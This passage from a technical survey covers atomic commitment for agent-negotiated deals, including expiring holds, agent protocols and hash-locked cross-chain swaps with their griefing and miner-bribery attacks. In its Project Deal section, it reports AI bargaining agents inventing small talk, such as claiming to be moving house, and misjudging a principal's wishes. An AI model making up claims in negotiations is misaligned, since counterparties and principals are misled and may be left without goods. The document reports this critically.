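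If both holds had expired, the coordinator would have reported a 404 error, and the transaction would still have been all-or-nothing. Here it reports "409 Conflict", with a log of which reservations it could confirm. Pardon and Pautasso say that people must then sort out the result. The manufacturer can ask whether the lorry is still free or spend its remaining 100 on another haulier. It can also ask the supplier to cancel the confirmed order, possibly for a fee, which is a form of compensation.

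The coordinator can make this outcome rarer by refusing to start when any hold is about to expire. With a required margin of five minutes, it would have confirmed nothing at 11:39, and both holds would have lapsed. It would also have helped to confirm the haulier first and wait for the answer, because the 404 would then have arrived before the manufacturer had bought anything. The supplier's hold could still have failed afterwards, but the manufacturer would have been left with a lorry costing 60 instead of parts costing 900. Neither precaution is certain to work, since a message can take longer than any margin.

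Longer holds would help the buyer, but the supplier cannot sell reserved units to anyone else. Pardon and Pautasso suggest that the supplier could charge for a longer hold. This would also make it expensive for a rival to repeatedly reserve units it does not intend to buy.

### More acceptances than a company can keep

Software can copy a buying agent at almost no cost, so the manufacturer could bargain with many suppliers at once. Xu and Zhu (2026), in *Parallelism or Concession?*, model a buyer that needs only one seller and has time for only one round of negotiation. It contacts *m* sellers with the same maximum price, and each accepts independently with probability *q*. Then:

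- the chance of at least one acceptance is *S* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ
- the expected number of surplus acceptances is *mq* − *S*
- the chance of two or more acceptances is *S* − *mq*(1 − *q*)ᵐ⁻¹

With three suppliers that each accept half the time, the manufacturer finds at least one in 87.5% of cases, but two or three accept in 50%.

Contacting one more seller helps only if all the others refuse, which becomes less likely with every seller added. The cost of contacting the extra seller and the chance that it also accepts stay the same. The best number of sellers to contact is therefore often well below the number available. Contacting more sellers also lets the buyer offer each one less, because the buyer no longer depends on any single seller.

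In one market with 20 sellers, Xu and Zhu find that the most profitable plan is to offer 13 of them a price so low that each has only a 16.1% chance of accepting. The buyer then finds a seller 90% of the time. By the formulas above, it also gets two or more acceptances in 64% of orders, and an average of 1.2 surplus acceptances per order. The plan is profitable because each surplus acceptance costs only 0.05 in the model, while sellers' minimum prices average 1. If every acceptance were an order for 90 units that the manufacturer could not cancel, each surplus acceptance would cost it up to 900.

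With expiring holds, a buyer that received surplus acceptances could confirm one hold and let the others lapse with little loss. The sellers who had kept their goods off the market would bear the loss instead. A supplier whose agents offer the same 90 units to three buyers can also receive surplus acceptances, but it cannot honor them.

These results come from formulas and simulations, with no bargaining by language models, and they assume that sellers decide independently. A steel shortage could break that assumption by making all suppliers refuse together. When Xu and Zhu made sellers' minimum prices strongly correlated in another market, the expected profit of a plan that assumed independence fell from 0.519 to 0.042. Contacting 4 sellers instead of 14, at a higher price, raised it to 0.169.

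### What agent protocols record

Agents from different companies also need a common format for their messages. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines an open standard in which one agent gives another a task and follows its progress. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for such standards, A2A treats the other agent as opaque. The client sees a description of the agent, a task number and the states the task passes through, but not the agent's tools, memory or plan.

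Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists four final states: completed, failed, canceled and rejected. According to Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, "completed" means the task finished successfully, but the agent doing the work reports this itself. Suppose the manufacturer asks the supplier's agent to arrange 90 units for Monday. The agent enters an order in the supplier's system and marks the task completed. The parts may still be in the warehouse, or the supplier may not have them.

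Wang and colleagues treat finishing a task and fulfilling an obligation separately. Their system counts a delivery obligation as met only if there is evidence, such as an inspection report, that comes from an agreed source and refers to that obligation in that version of the contract. Proof that parts arrived, for example, would not show that they passed inspection or that payment was due.

Cancelling a task is similarly limited. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for the cancel request, says that if the agent supports cancellation, the client should expect no more updates on the task. Cancelling does not return a payment or put 90 units back on sale. The Agentic AI Foundation lists six operations in version 1.0, which let an agent send messages and look up, follow or cancel tasks. None lets an agent prepare tasks at two companies and then commit both.

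Shopping protocols come closer to a commitment. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, and the Universal Commerce Protocol, which Google developed with Shopify and other retailers, both build a purchase around a checkout session. The seller's server keeps the session, including the items and the total price, so the buyer's agent works from the seller's current terms instead of its own memory of a chat. The agent creates and updates the session, then either completes it, which produces an order, or cancels it. AP2, a related payment protocol, adds signed mandates that record what the principal authorized. But each session covers a purchase from one seller. If the manufacturer completes its session with the supplier and its session with the haulier then fails, it again has 90 units and no lorry.

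### Changing an agreement already in force

Suppose a road closes, and the agents for the supplier, the haulier and the manufacturer agree to move delivery from Monday to Wednesday. They don't discuss the payment that the manufacturer owes once the parts pass inspection. The haulier may now treat Wednesday as the agreed date while the supplier still expects to be paid on the old schedule.

In a collaboration contract, an amendment must deal with every outstanding obligation, including a payment whose condition has not been met. The system checks the amendment against its own record of obligations and rejects it if it omits the payment. The amendment must mark each old obligation as carried over unchanged, fulfilled, excused, breached or waived, and give grounds. The companies then confirm one hash that covers both the new terms and the treatment of the old obligations. The old version stays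 in force until the new one replaces it in a single write, so the Monday deadline keeps running while the manufacturer's agent waits for its principal's approval.

Wang and colleagues tested five versions of their system, each with one or more rules removed, in simulated business deals run by AI agents. For each version, they ran 50 ordinary cases and 50 challenge cases both with and without the removed rules, for a total of 1,000 runs of up to 37 rounds each. The challenge cases contained traps, such as an obligation that is easy to forget. The table gives the number of challenge cases that ended in the correct state.

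| Rule removed | With all rules | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The list of obligations comes from the system's record | 37 of 50 | 16 of 50 |
| The list includes obligations whose condition has not been met | 1 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Old and new obligations change together or not at all | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| All affected companies sign before the contract closes | 31 of 50 | 37 of 50 |
| The first, third and fourth rules, plus a check on where evidence came from | 30 of 50 | 41 of 50 |

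The first row shows the favourable result, 74% with the rule against 32% without it. The rule did no measurable harm in ordinary cases, where agents got 30 of 50 right either way. But only part of the improvement came from blocking bad amendments. In 17 of the 24 cases that agents got right only with the rule, the runs without it had gone wrong earlier, when agents repeated themselves or stopped too soon.

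The only other statistically significant difference was unfavorable to the system. Agents did worse when the list included obligations whose condition had not been met, and the logs were not detailed enough to show whether the rule had blocked lawful changes or unsafe shortcuts. The challenge cases could not show the effect of the all-or-nothing rule, the one closest to atomicity, because no run reached the correct end state with or without it. In ordinary cases, 31 of 50 runs ended correctly with that rule and 35 of 50 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

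A larger comparison, on 477 cases, found no advantage for the system as a whole. The system produced a correct result in 11.1% of cases, against 11.3% for a version assembled from separate modules with the same functions. Most attempts to activate an agreement failed, often because a company's confirmation was missing. Agents succeeded in 19 of the 294 cases where they tried with the system, and in 77 of 467 with the modular version. The agents ran on a fairly small open-weight model with its reasoning mode switched off, so stronger models might do better.

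Three agents carried one deal from first offer to closure, including an amendment, in a case the developers already knew. The companies activated a contract with a delivery deadline one time step away, although transport took two. The system had checked that the deadline was in the future but not that it could be met. The first delivery was late, and the buyer later waived the delay.

### Agents agree, people deliver

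Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which people carried out deals made by their AI agents. In December 2025, the company gave 69 employees a budget of $100 each, and its AI model Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then posted offers, haggled in ordinary language and closed deals without asking anyone for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Afterwards, the employees met and exchanged the goods.

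The agents did not always state facts or reflect their principals' wishes accurately. One agent made up a claim that it was busy moving into a new home. Another bought its principal the same snowboard he already owned. The invented small talk did no harm among colleagues, but a supplier's agent that claimed nonexistent stock could leave the manufacturer without parts.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel and honoured the deals from only one. Agents also reached agreements in the other three, but nobody handed anything over. Anthropic promised employees that they could carry out the deals in the real market, and it settled the money by paying out each person's budget afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold. If a seller had failed to bring the snowboard, Anthropic could have adjusted two gift cards. The manufacturer and the supplier have no common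 employer to make such a promise or settle their payments.

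## Swapping two digital assets with hash locks and deadlines

Two strangers can trade assets held on ledgers through an atomic swap, in which the ledgers take the place of a common employer or a trusted third party. Tier Nolan introduced the method on a Bitcoin forum in 2013, according to *4-Swap* (Singh, Ribeiro and Mandal, 2025). It stayed largely theoretical until 2017, when Litecoin founder Charlie Lee exchanged 10 litecoins for 0.1167 bitcoin, as *Enhancing Blockchain Cross Chain Interoperability* (2025) recounts.

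Atomic swaps are consistent with the proofs that two parties cannot exchange fairly without help, because the two ledgers provide that help. Both parties trust the ledgers to follow their published rules and to record valid transactions in time. Most of the ways a swap can go wrong involve a ledger failing to record a valid transaction in time.

### How the swap works

A swap places two conditions on each asset. A hash lock releases the asset to the counterparty if the counterparty reveals the secret that produces a published hash. A time lock returns the asset to its owner if nobody has revealed the secret by a deadline.

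Suppose Alice wants to swap an asset worth 100 on one ledger for Bob's asset, also worth 100, on another. *Hedging Against Sore Loser Attacks in Cross-Chain Transactions* (Xue and Herlihy, 2021) describes the standard procedure. It measures time in units of Δ, an upper bound on how long it takes for one party to change a ledger and the other to notice.

1. Alice generates a random secret and computes its hash. She locks her asset in a smart contract that pays Bob if he presents the secret before time 3Δ, and otherwise refunds her.
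2. Bob sees Alice's contract within time Δ. He locks his asset on his own ledger under the same hash, in a contract that pays Alice if she presents the secret before 2Δ.
3. Alice sees Bob's contract and sends it the secret. She receives Bob's asset, and the secret is now public on Bob's ledger.
4. Bob copies the secret and sends it to Alice's contract before 3Δ. He receives Alice's asset.

Xue and Herlihy suggest a Δ of about 12 hours, so Alice's lock lasts until hour 36 and Bob's until hour 24. Alice must keep the secret private until Bob has locked his asset. If her agent included it in a message by mistake, Bob could take her asset without locking his own.

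### Why Alice's lock must last longer

The 12 hours between the two deadlines give Bob time to use the secret. If both locks expired at hour 24 instead, Alice could wait until a minute before the deadline to claim Bob's asset. Bob would then have one minute to find the secret and get his own claim recorded. If he failed, Alice would take her asset back and own both.

Reversing the deadlines would be worse. If Alice's lock expired at hour 24 and Bob's at hour 36, she could wait for her refund, then reveal the secret and take Bob's asset as well. Bob could not prevent this even if he watched both ledgers constantly.

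Bob therefore has to check the deadline in Alice's contract before he locks anything, and Alice has to check the hash, the amount and the deadline in Bob's contract before she reveals the secret.

### What happens if someone stops

| Who stops, and when | Alice ends up with | Bob ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, before locking | Her own asset | His own asset |
| Bob, after Alice locks | Her own asset, from hour 36 | His own asset, never locked |
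| Alice, after both lock | Her own asset, from hour 36 | His own asset, from hour 24 |
| Bob, after Alice reveals the secret | Both assets | Nothing |
| Nobody | Bob's asset | Alice's asset |

Someone loses an asset only in the fourth case. Bob has no reason to stop there on purpose, but his agent may crash or lose its connection.

The closest large dataset on this failure comes from Lightning, a Bitcoin payment network in which intermediaries forward payments using pairs of locks with the same hash. Like Bob, an intermediary pays out when someone reveals the secret and must then use that secret to collect its own money before a later deadline. Kumar (2026), in *What Does It Cost to Force-Close a Lightning Channel?*, traced the payments that ended up on the Bitcoin ledger. Between 2021 and October 2026, intermediaries paid out without collecting in only 38 of these payments, losing 0.44 bitcoin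 in total. In all 38, the secret was public before the sender's refund went through, typically 58 blocks (almost ten hours) earlier. This suggests that the intermediaries were offline or failed to act, and that a wider gap between the deadlines would have helped only those that came back in time.

In the same data, between 1.0% and 2.4% of the claims Kumar traced reached the ledger at or after the deadline in most years, but in 2024 the figure was 16.0%. On Bitcoin, a late claim can still succeed if the other party has not yet taken its refund.

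### The free option

Once Bob has locked his asset, Alice can wait until just before hour 24 to decide whether she wants it. Suppose her own asset stays at 100, while Bob's will be worth either 110 or 90 by then, with equal probability. If she had to complete the swap, she would gain 10 or lose 10, which averages to zero. But she can complete it at 110 and let it lapse at 90. She then gains 10 half the time and loses nothing otherwise, for an average gain of 5. Bob loses 5 on average compared with keeping his asset.

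An American call option is the right to buy at a fixed price at any time before a deadline, and the buyer normally pays for it. Mazumdar (2022), in *Towards faster settlement in HTLC-based Cross-Chain Atomic Swaps*, points out that Alice pays nothing for hers. Bob also has a free option earlier in the swap, because he can decline to lock his asset if Alice's loses value after she has locked it.

Mazumdar models when each party would continue. Alice presumably had a reason to want the trade, so she gets an extra benefit from completing it. If that benefit is worth 2% of what she receives, and there are no fees, waiting costs or expected price changes, she completes whenever Bob's asset is worth at least 100/1.02, or about 98. Bob locks his asset only if its price is within a certain range. If the price is higher, he prefers to keep the asset, and if it is lower, he expects Alice to abandon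 the swap and leave his asset locked for nothing.

Longer deadlines therefore protect Bob against a crash but make Alice's option more valuable. In the price model Mazumdar uses, typical price changes grow with the square root of time, so they are roughly twice as large over a lock that lasts four times as long.

### Griefing

A party can also start a swap with no intention of completing it, just to tie up the other side's asset, which is called griefing. Bob can do this without locking anything of his own. If his agent agreed to swaps with 50 people and then ignored them, 5,000 worth of their assets would sit idle for up to 36 hours, and each person would have to pay a transaction fee to get a refund.

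Alice loses more than Bob if she griefs him, because she has to lock her asset first. Mazumdar measures the loss by multiplying the amount locked by how long it stays locked. If Bob locks his 100 at hour 12 and Alice never claims it, he loses the use of 100 for 12 hours, but she loses the use of 100 for 36. Her larger loss may not deter her if she is a competitor who wants Bob out of the market for the day.

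### Bribing block producers

The deadlines protect the parties only if claims reach the ledger in time. The operators who add blocks of transactions to a ledger, called miners on Bitcoin, choose which transactions to include. They usually choose those with the highest fees, so a party can pay them to leave a claim out until the deadline has passed.

Singh and colleagues describe two such attacks:

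- **Bob bribes the producers on his ledger.** Alice's claim waits in a public queue before it enters a block, so Bob can read the secret there. He uses it to take Alice's asset while the producers hold back her claim. At hour 24 he takes his own asset back.
- **Alice bribes the producers on her ledger.** She claims Bob's asset as normal, then pays producers to hold back his claim until hour 36, when she takes her refund.

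Either way, one party ends up with both assets even though the other followed every step. *MAD-HTLC* (2020) pointed out that on Bitcoin and Ethereum at the time, an attacker could have captured tens of thousands of dollars with a bribe of a few dollars.

Whether such a bribe works depends on how many producers are willing to wait for it. Avarikioti, Fuchsbauer and colleagues (2025), in *A Composable Game-Theoretic Framework for Blockchains*, assume that some producers always take the best fee available now. If these producers control 2% of Bitcoin's mining power, a lock of 144 blocks, about a day, withstands any bribe smaller than 36 times the fee on the delayed claim. Even an unlimited bribe fails if one of them produces a block before the deadline. The chance that none of them does is 0.98 raised to the number of blocks, which is 5.5% for 144 blocks and 23% for the 72 blocks that Bob has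 to make his claim.

Using the free option to wait is therefore risky for Alice. If she waits until three blocks before her deadline, Bob needs to delay her claim by only three blocks, and there is a 94% chance that none of these miners produces any of them. Ledgers such as Ethereum, which publish a schedule of upcoming block producers, can be more vulnerable because an attacker can see in advance whom to pay.

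*MAD-HTLC* proposes giving block producers a financial incentive not to cooperate with the attacker. The sender of a payment locks an extra deposit and must reveal a second secret to get a refund. The recipient's claim reveals the first secret, so any producer who sees both the claim and a competing refund can use the two secrets to take the payment and the deposit. The attacker would have to offer a producer more than that total to make cooperation worthwhile.

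However, *He-HTLC* (Wadhwa, Stöter and colleagues, 2023) showed that the design remains vulnerable to producers who do more than wait for these secrets. A producer might, for example, pay a party to cheat, which is known as reverse bribery. The paper's own version gives a producer only part of the confiscated money and destroys the rest, which makes collusion less profitable. *Decentralized Exchange that Mitigate a Bribery Attack* (2025) reports a further weakness in both designs when producers collude.

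### Paying a premium for the option

Xue and Herlihy address griefing by making each party deposit a premium on the other's ledger before anyone locks a main asset. A party that abandons the swap pays compensation.

The difficulty is that a contract on Alice's ledger cannot see Bob's ledger. If nobody claims Alice's asset, the contract cannot tell whether Bob walked away or Alice never revealed the secret. It therefore gives Bob's premium to Alice in both cases, and Alice has to deposit enough to pay that back and compensate Bob too. If they agree on compensation of 2 each, Bob deposits 2 and Alice deposits 4:

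- If Bob never locks his asset after Alice has locked hers, she gets her 4 back and also receives his 2.
- If Alice never claims after both have locked, Bob receives her 4 and she receives his 2, so he is 2 ahead.
- If the swap completes, both get their premiums back.

A premium of this size compensates for a locked asset but does not remove the free option. When Bob's asset falls to 90, Alice loses 10 by completing the swap and only 2 by stopping, so she still stops. The premium reduces her expected gain from 5 to 4. It would have to be 10, a tenth of the asset's value, to bring that gain to zero. Alice could instead pay Bob a fee of 5 that he keeps whether or not she completes the swap.

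Premiums also move the last deadline from 3Δ to 6Δ (from 36 hours to 72) and increase the number of ledger transactions from four to six. Each party must already own some currency on the ledger where it wants to receive an asset.

Someone must still deposit first, and the other party can then walk away. Xue and Herlihy think this risk cannot be eliminated but can be made very small by using small premiums to protect the deposit of larger ones. If both assets are worth $1,000,000 and each premium is 1% of what it protects, three rounds of premiums reduce the largest unprotected deposit to (3 × 1,000,000 + 1,000,000)/100³, or $4.

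### Four transactions instead of six

Nadahalli, Khabbazian and Wattenhofer, in *Grief-free Atomic Swaps*, noted that a premium may be locked for even longer than the asset it protects. Their 2022 design locks one of the premiums together with an asset, which saves a transaction. Singh and colleagues do this on both ledgers, so that 4-Swap needs only four transactions, as many as the original swap:

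1. Alice and Bob exchange hashes and signed transactions privately. Each receives the transaction that locks the other's asset.
2. Alice publishes the transaction that locks Bob's asset together with her premium.
3. Bob publishes the transaction that locks Alice's asset together with his premium.
4. Alice reveals the secret to claim Bob's asset and recover her premium. She must wait for a set time to pass, unless Bob gives her another secret that lets her claim early.
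5. Bob uses her secret to claim Alice's asset and recover his premium.

If Alice stops after both assets are locked, each party gets its own asset back along with the other's premium. Alice's premium is larger, so she loses the difference. To prevent bribery, each party also locks a deposit with its own asset. Following *MAD-HTLC*, the design lets a block producer who sees both a claim and a competing refund take everything.

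These savings add a risk for Bob. Suppose his agent crashes just after Alice has locked his asset in step 2. If Bob neither responds nor takes an early refund before the waiting time ends, Alice can take his asset without ever locking hers. In the original swap, Bob loses nothing if his agent crashes before he locks his asset.

The protection against bribery also relies on deterrence. If someone attempts a bribe, the producer takes both parties' assets, including the innocent party's. Singh and colleagues prove that parties and producers seeking to maximize their holdings have no reason to deviate, but a party willing to lose its own asset to hurt a rival could still do so. They also assume that losing a premium outweighs any gain a party could make from the exchange, and guaranteeing this can be expensive when prices are volatile.

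Singh and colleagues compare the main designs as follows:

| Design | Transactions, worst case | Protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Original swap | 4 | Neither griefing nor bribery |
| Xue and Herlihy | 6 | Griefing only |
| Nadahalli and colleagues | 5 | Griefing only |
| Rapidash | 6 | Bribery, including reverse bribery, but not griefing |
| 4-Swap | 4 | Griefing and bribery, but not reverse bribery |

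Rapidash, a design by Chung, Masserova and colleagues, stays secure even if a trader colludes with block producers. Singh and colleagues estimate that 4-Swap would need six transactions in the worst case to also resist reverse bribery, and they leave open whether four could be enough.

Rapidash assumed that parties respond only to rewards within the swap, so Chung, Masserova and colleagues (2025) built a version that also protects honest parties when a counterparty has an outside reward for cheating, as long as that reward is below a known limit. In *HedgeSwap*, Hou, Chen and colleagues (2026) extended premiums to ledgers that can check signatures but not hash locks. They found that simply copying the older designs made several refund deadlines overlap, and they removed the premium's deadline.

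### Swaps in practice

Several services offer swaps to the public. eigenwallet's *What is eigenswap?* estimates that its software has exchanged more than €80 million worth of Bitcoin and Monero, which is more private than Bitcoin. Garden's *Atomic Swap Protocols in 2026* puts that company's total at over $2.4 billion. Neither figure shows what share of swaps are completed or how often people abandon them because the price has moved.

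Sellers on eigenwallet usually charge 0.5% to 4% above the market price, which may partly compensate them for the risk of a locked asset. Customers must also stay online. If a swap has not completed after about 12 hours, either party can cancel it, and the customer has about 24 hours to collect a Bitcoin refund. The software does this automatically, but if it is not running, the seller can take the Bitcoin as a penalty.

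Other services handle more of the swap for the customer but require some of the trust that swaps were meant to remove. In the system that 1inch's *Atomic swaps* describes, a customer signs one order and professional traders called resolvers compete to fill it. The winner funds both locks and pays the fees. A deposit rewards whoever completes or refunds a stalled swap. However, a relayer passes the secret to the resolver, and the security firm OpenZeppelin (2025), which audited the system, notes that 1inch runs this relayer. In an earlier audit, OpenZeppelin (2024) warned that the relayer must check the second lock before releasing the secret, because a resolver could otherwise set deadlines that harm the customer.

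### What a swap cannot deliver

A swap works only between assets that a ledger can transfer. If the manufacturer swapped 900 in digital money for a token that entitles its holder to 90 units, it would receive the token, but the supplier would still have to honour it.

The ledger stops the supplier from transferring one token to two buyers, but not from issuing two tokens for the same 90 units. Even if the haulier sold a token for the journey, a two-party swap would cover only one of the manufacturer's two purchases.

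## Deals among three or more parties on separate ledgers

A swap can include more than two parties if all of them lock their assets under the same hash. Herlihy (2018), in *Atomic Cross-Chain Swaps*, worked out when this is possible. He draws each party as a point and each transfer as an arrow from giver to receiver. A good protocol completes all transfers if everyone follows it, never leaves a party who follows it worse off, and gives no group a reason to depart from it. With hash locks and time locks, such a protocol exists only under two conditions:

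- Following the arrows leads from every party to every other.
- The parties who create secrets, called leaders, include at least one member of every closed loop of arrows.

### A ring of three

Herlihy's example is a car sale. Alice wants Carol's Cadillac but has only alt-coins, a minor digital currency. Carol wants bitcoins, and Bob will trade his bitcoins for alt-coins. The car's title is also recorded on a ledger. As before, Δ is enough time for one party to change a ledger and another to notice the change.

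1. Alice creates a secret and locks her alt-coins for Bob until 6Δ.
2. Bob sees her lock and locks his bitcoins for Carol under the same hash until 5Δ.
3. Carol sees Bob's lock and locks the car's title for Alice until 4Δ.
4. Alice sends the secret to Carol's contract and receives the title.
5. Carol copies the secret and collects Bob's bitcoins.
6. Bob copies it in turn and collects Alice's alt-coins.

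The parties lock their assets in the order of the transfers, and the secret passes between them in the reverse order. Bob and Carol each have at least Δ to collect what they are owed after someone takes their asset. If Carol stops after Alice has taken the title, Bob gets his bitcoins back and only Carol loses.

Without the first condition, Carol could receive the bitcoins and give nothing in return. Alice and Bob would together be better off not paying her, so no protocol could rely on them to do it.

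The second condition prevents a standstill. A party that is not a leader must wait for its incoming assets to be locked before locking its own, because otherwise the others could take its assets without locking theirs. If the ring had no leader, Alice would wait for Carol, Carol for Bob, and Bob for Alice. Alice can safely go first because only she knows the secret. If each of the three traded with both of the others, one leader would not be enough, because the other two would still wait for each other.

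If everyone follows the protocol, it finishes within 2Δ times the length of the longest route. The longest route in the ring is three arrows, all the way round, so the limit is 6Δ, or 72 hours if Δ is 12 hours. If someone stops, refunds become available within the same limit. The data the parties publish grows with the number of arrows times the number of leaders. Storage in Herlihy's general protocol grows with the square of the number of arrows, because every contract keeps a copy of the whole graph.

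The manufacturer's purchase also fits this scheme, provided that the supplier issues a digital title to the 90 units and the haulier issues a token for the journey. The manufacturer pays 900 to the supplier and 60 to the haulier, and receives a token from each. Every loop passes through the manufacturer, so one secret is enough. Its agent locks both payments under the same hash and reveals the secret only after seeing both tokens locked. If the haulier has no lorry, the agent does not reveal the secret and all the locks expire. Under this scheme, the manufacturer can end up with a title and no transport only if its own agent fails to claim the haulier's token in time.

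### Cheaper designs for complicated swaps

When a swap needs several leaders, fixed deadlines no longer work. Each party needs a later deadline for collecting an asset than for handing one over, which is impossible around a loop of non-leaders because every deadline would have to be later than the next. Herlihy therefore makes the deadline depend on the route a secret has taken. Each party that passes on the secret adds its signature, and each signature extends the deadline by Δ. The contract stores the graph so that it can check that the route exists.

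Clark, Georgiou and colleagues (2024), in *On HTLC-Based Protocols for Multi-Party Cross-Chain Swaps*, consider these contracts too intricate for much practical use, and determined exactly which graphs need only ordinary hash and time locks. Imoto, Sudo and colleagues (2019), in *Atomic Cross-Chain Swaps with Improved Space and Local Time Complexity*, kept the growing deadlines, but their contract counts signatures without checking the route. The contract no longer needs a copy of the graph, so storage grows with the number of arrows times the number of parties.

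*Atomic Transfer Graphs* (Dübler, Badaloni and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs only one leader and simple payment conditions that even Bitcoin supports. Each transfer has a series of alternative locks, one for each route by which claims can spread from the leader. The paper also reports the cost of one transfer in a three-party swap on a local Ethereum test ledger, measured in gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation and storage.

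| Design | Setting up the contract | Claiming | Refunding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herlihy | 2,080,742 | 385,027 | 34,809 to 315,129 |
| Imoto and colleagues | 1,278,108 | 57,433 to 92,213 | 34,417 |
| Dübler and colleagues | 865,120 | 45,478 to 96,427 | 80,666 |

The newest design costs far less to set up than the other two, but its refunds cost more than theirs do in their best cases because the owner must close the alternative locks one at a time.

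Dübler and colleagues also relax Herlihy's first condition, requiring only that one party be reachable from all the others. This allows crowdfunding, where several people pay one recipient and get nothing back on the ledger. It does not contradict Herlihy's proof, because their guarantee is weaker. If a party's asset is transferred, that party must receive everything the graph promises it, which may be nothing.

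### A broker who owns nothing

Some ordinary deals cannot be structured as swaps. In Herlihy and colleagues' main example, Bob will sell two theatre tickets for 100 coins, and Carol will pay 101 for them. Alice wants to buy the tickets from Bob and sell them to Carol, but she starts with neither tickets nor coins. Each row of the table shows what a party gives, and each column shows what a party receives.

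| | To Alice | To Bob | To Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From Alice** | – | 100 coins | Tickets |
| **From Bob** | Tickets | – | – |
| **From Carol** | 101 coins | – | – |

A swap would require Alice to lock 100 coins and the tickets before she had received either. The manufacturer would have the same problem if it wanted to pay the supplier with money from its customer in the same deal. Swaps do not work for auctions either, because nobody knows who will pay until the bids are in.

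Herlihy and colleagues therefore allow parties to pass on assets that they own only provisionally. Their deals have five phases:

1. **Clearing.** A matching service tells the parties who is taking part and what each should transfer. Nobody has to trust it, because everyone checks the terms later.
2. **Escrow.** Bob places the tickets in a contract on the ticket ledger, and Carol places 101 coins in one on the coin ledger. Bob can no longer sell the tickets to anyone else.
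3. **Tentative transfer.** Bob assigns the tickets to Alice, who assigns them to Carol. Carol assigns 101 coins to Alice, who assigns 100 to Bob. The contracts record who will own each asset if the deal succeeds and who will get it back if the deal fails.
4. **Validation.** Each party checks that its incoming assets are in escrow and decides whether it still wants the deal. Carol, for example, checks the seats and the price.
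5. **Commit.** The parties vote. If all of them vote to commit, the tentative transfers become permanent. Otherwise, Bob and Carol get their assets back.

The vote is the difficult part because a contract on the coin ledger cannot read the ticket ledger. Herlihy and colleagues offer two ways to run the vote.

### Votes with deadlines

In the timelock protocol, each contract releases its asset once it has votes from all three parties. Bob has a reason to vote on the coin ledger, where he gets paid, but little reason to vote on the ticket ledger. Carol wants the tickets, so once Bob's vote is public, she will copy it to the ticket ledger. Bob will likewise copy Carol's vote from the ticket ledger to the coin ledger. Alice has a reason to vote on both ledgers.

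Giving Alice one deadline on each ledger does not work, because each deadline would have to be at least Δ later than the other. Suppose that Δ is 12 hours, Bob and Carol have voted on both ledgers, and Alice's deadline on the coin ledger is hour 24. If she votes there at the last moment, her vote releases the payment to Bob. Carol may need 12 hours to copy the vote to the ticket ledger, so the deadline there must be hour 36 or later. But Alice could instead vote first on the ticket ledger, just before hour 36. Bob would then need until hour 48 to copy her vote to the coin ledger, where the deadline is hour 24.

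The protocol avoids this contradiction by giving forwarded votes more time. Everyone who forwards a vote adds a signature to it. A contract accepts a vote until *t*₀ + |*p*|Δ, where *t*₀ is the agreed start of voting and |*p*| is the number of signatures in the chain *p*. Alice's own vote is therefore valid for 12 hours, and a copy that Carol has also signed is valid for 24. Nobody may sign the same vote twice, so with *N* parties no contract accepts a vote after *t*₀ + *N*Δ. If a vote is still missing then, at hour 36 in this example, the contract refunds the asset.

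To see why this protects an honest party, suppose Carol loses her coins but the ticket contract refunds Bob because it never received Alice's vote. The coin contract must have accepted that vote with some number of signatures, say *k*, before *t*₀ + *k*Δ. If Carol's signature was among them, she had already forwarded the vote to the ticket contract. If not, she could copy the vote, add her signature and submit it before *t*₀ + (*k* + 1)Δ, when the ticket contract would still accept it. Either way, the ticket contract would have received the vote, provided Carol's agent always responds within 12 hours. The same argument works for any honest party and any missing vote.

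#### When the broker completes only one side

Each contract counts votes separately, so two contracts can reach different outcomes. The currency broker who pays from her own stock can therefore complete her trade with Carol but not the one with Bob.

Bob posts his vote on the contract that holds Alice's 100 c-coins for him. Someone must copy the vote to the contract that holds his 101 b-coins, but only Alice has a reason to, since that contract would pay her. Her infected system fails to copy it, so Bob gets his b-coins back. The system still forwards the votes on Carol's side, and Carol pays 101 c-coins for 100 b-coins from Alice's stock.

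Alice could end up even worse off if Bob collected all three votes on the contract holding her 100 c-coins. He would receive those too, and Alice would have given up 100 b-coins for a net gain of one c-coin. Her failure cannot make Bob or Carol worse off, because each of them forwards the votes required for their own incoming payment.

### Votes on one shared ledger

In the other protocol, all parties vote on a single ledger, which Herlihy and colleagues call the certified blockchain. It may be a separate ledger or one that the deal already uses. The ledger records all votes in one order. If every party votes to commit before anyone votes to abort, the deal commits; otherwise, the first vote to abort cancels the deal. Each party then presents proof of the result to the contracts to collect its new assets or its refund.

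A party that has voted to commit can still vote to abort if the others take too long, although an honest party first gives them a reasonable time to vote. An abort vote has no effect once all the votes to commit are on the ledger. A party therefore cannot keep assets locked forever by refusing to vote, whereas a coordinator that stops responding in two-phase commit can.

There is also no deadline for collecting. An attacker who keeps Carol offline may stop her from voting, which makes the deal fail, but cannot take her coins without giving her the tickets. All honest parties get the same answer about whether the deal went through. But the parties depend on the shared ledger. If an attack stops it, their assets stay locked until it recovers. Its validators could also ignore votes on certain deals.

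The contracts that hold the assets also need a reliable way to check the result. If 3*f* + 1 known validators run the shared ledger and at most *f* are dishonest, a certificate with *f* + 1 signatures is sufficient, because at least one signer must be honest. Before voting, the parties must check that each contract lists the right validators.

A ledger that works like Bitcoin is less suitable, because its recent entries are not final. A party could secretly prepare a block containing a vote to abort while publicly voting to commit. If it finished the block in time, it could use the false record to recover its own assets and the true one to collect everyone else's. Waiting for more blocks would make this attack expensive but would also slow the deal.

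### Why long delays require a shared record

The timelock protocol needs no ledger that everyone uses, but it depends on a known limit on delays. Herlihy and colleagues sketched an argument in 2019 that every protocol needs at least one of the two, and gave a full proof in the 2021 journal version. The proof shows that if messages can take arbitrarily long, and all honest parties must eventually agree on whether the deal went through, then in some cases they must all use the same ledger.

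The argument adapts the method of Fischer, Lynch and Paterson. At the start, the deal may still commit or abort. It cannot stay undecided forever, so it must reach a critical moment when the outcome is open but the next step by any honest party will settle it. Suppose the deal will abort if Bob acts next and commit if Carol does.

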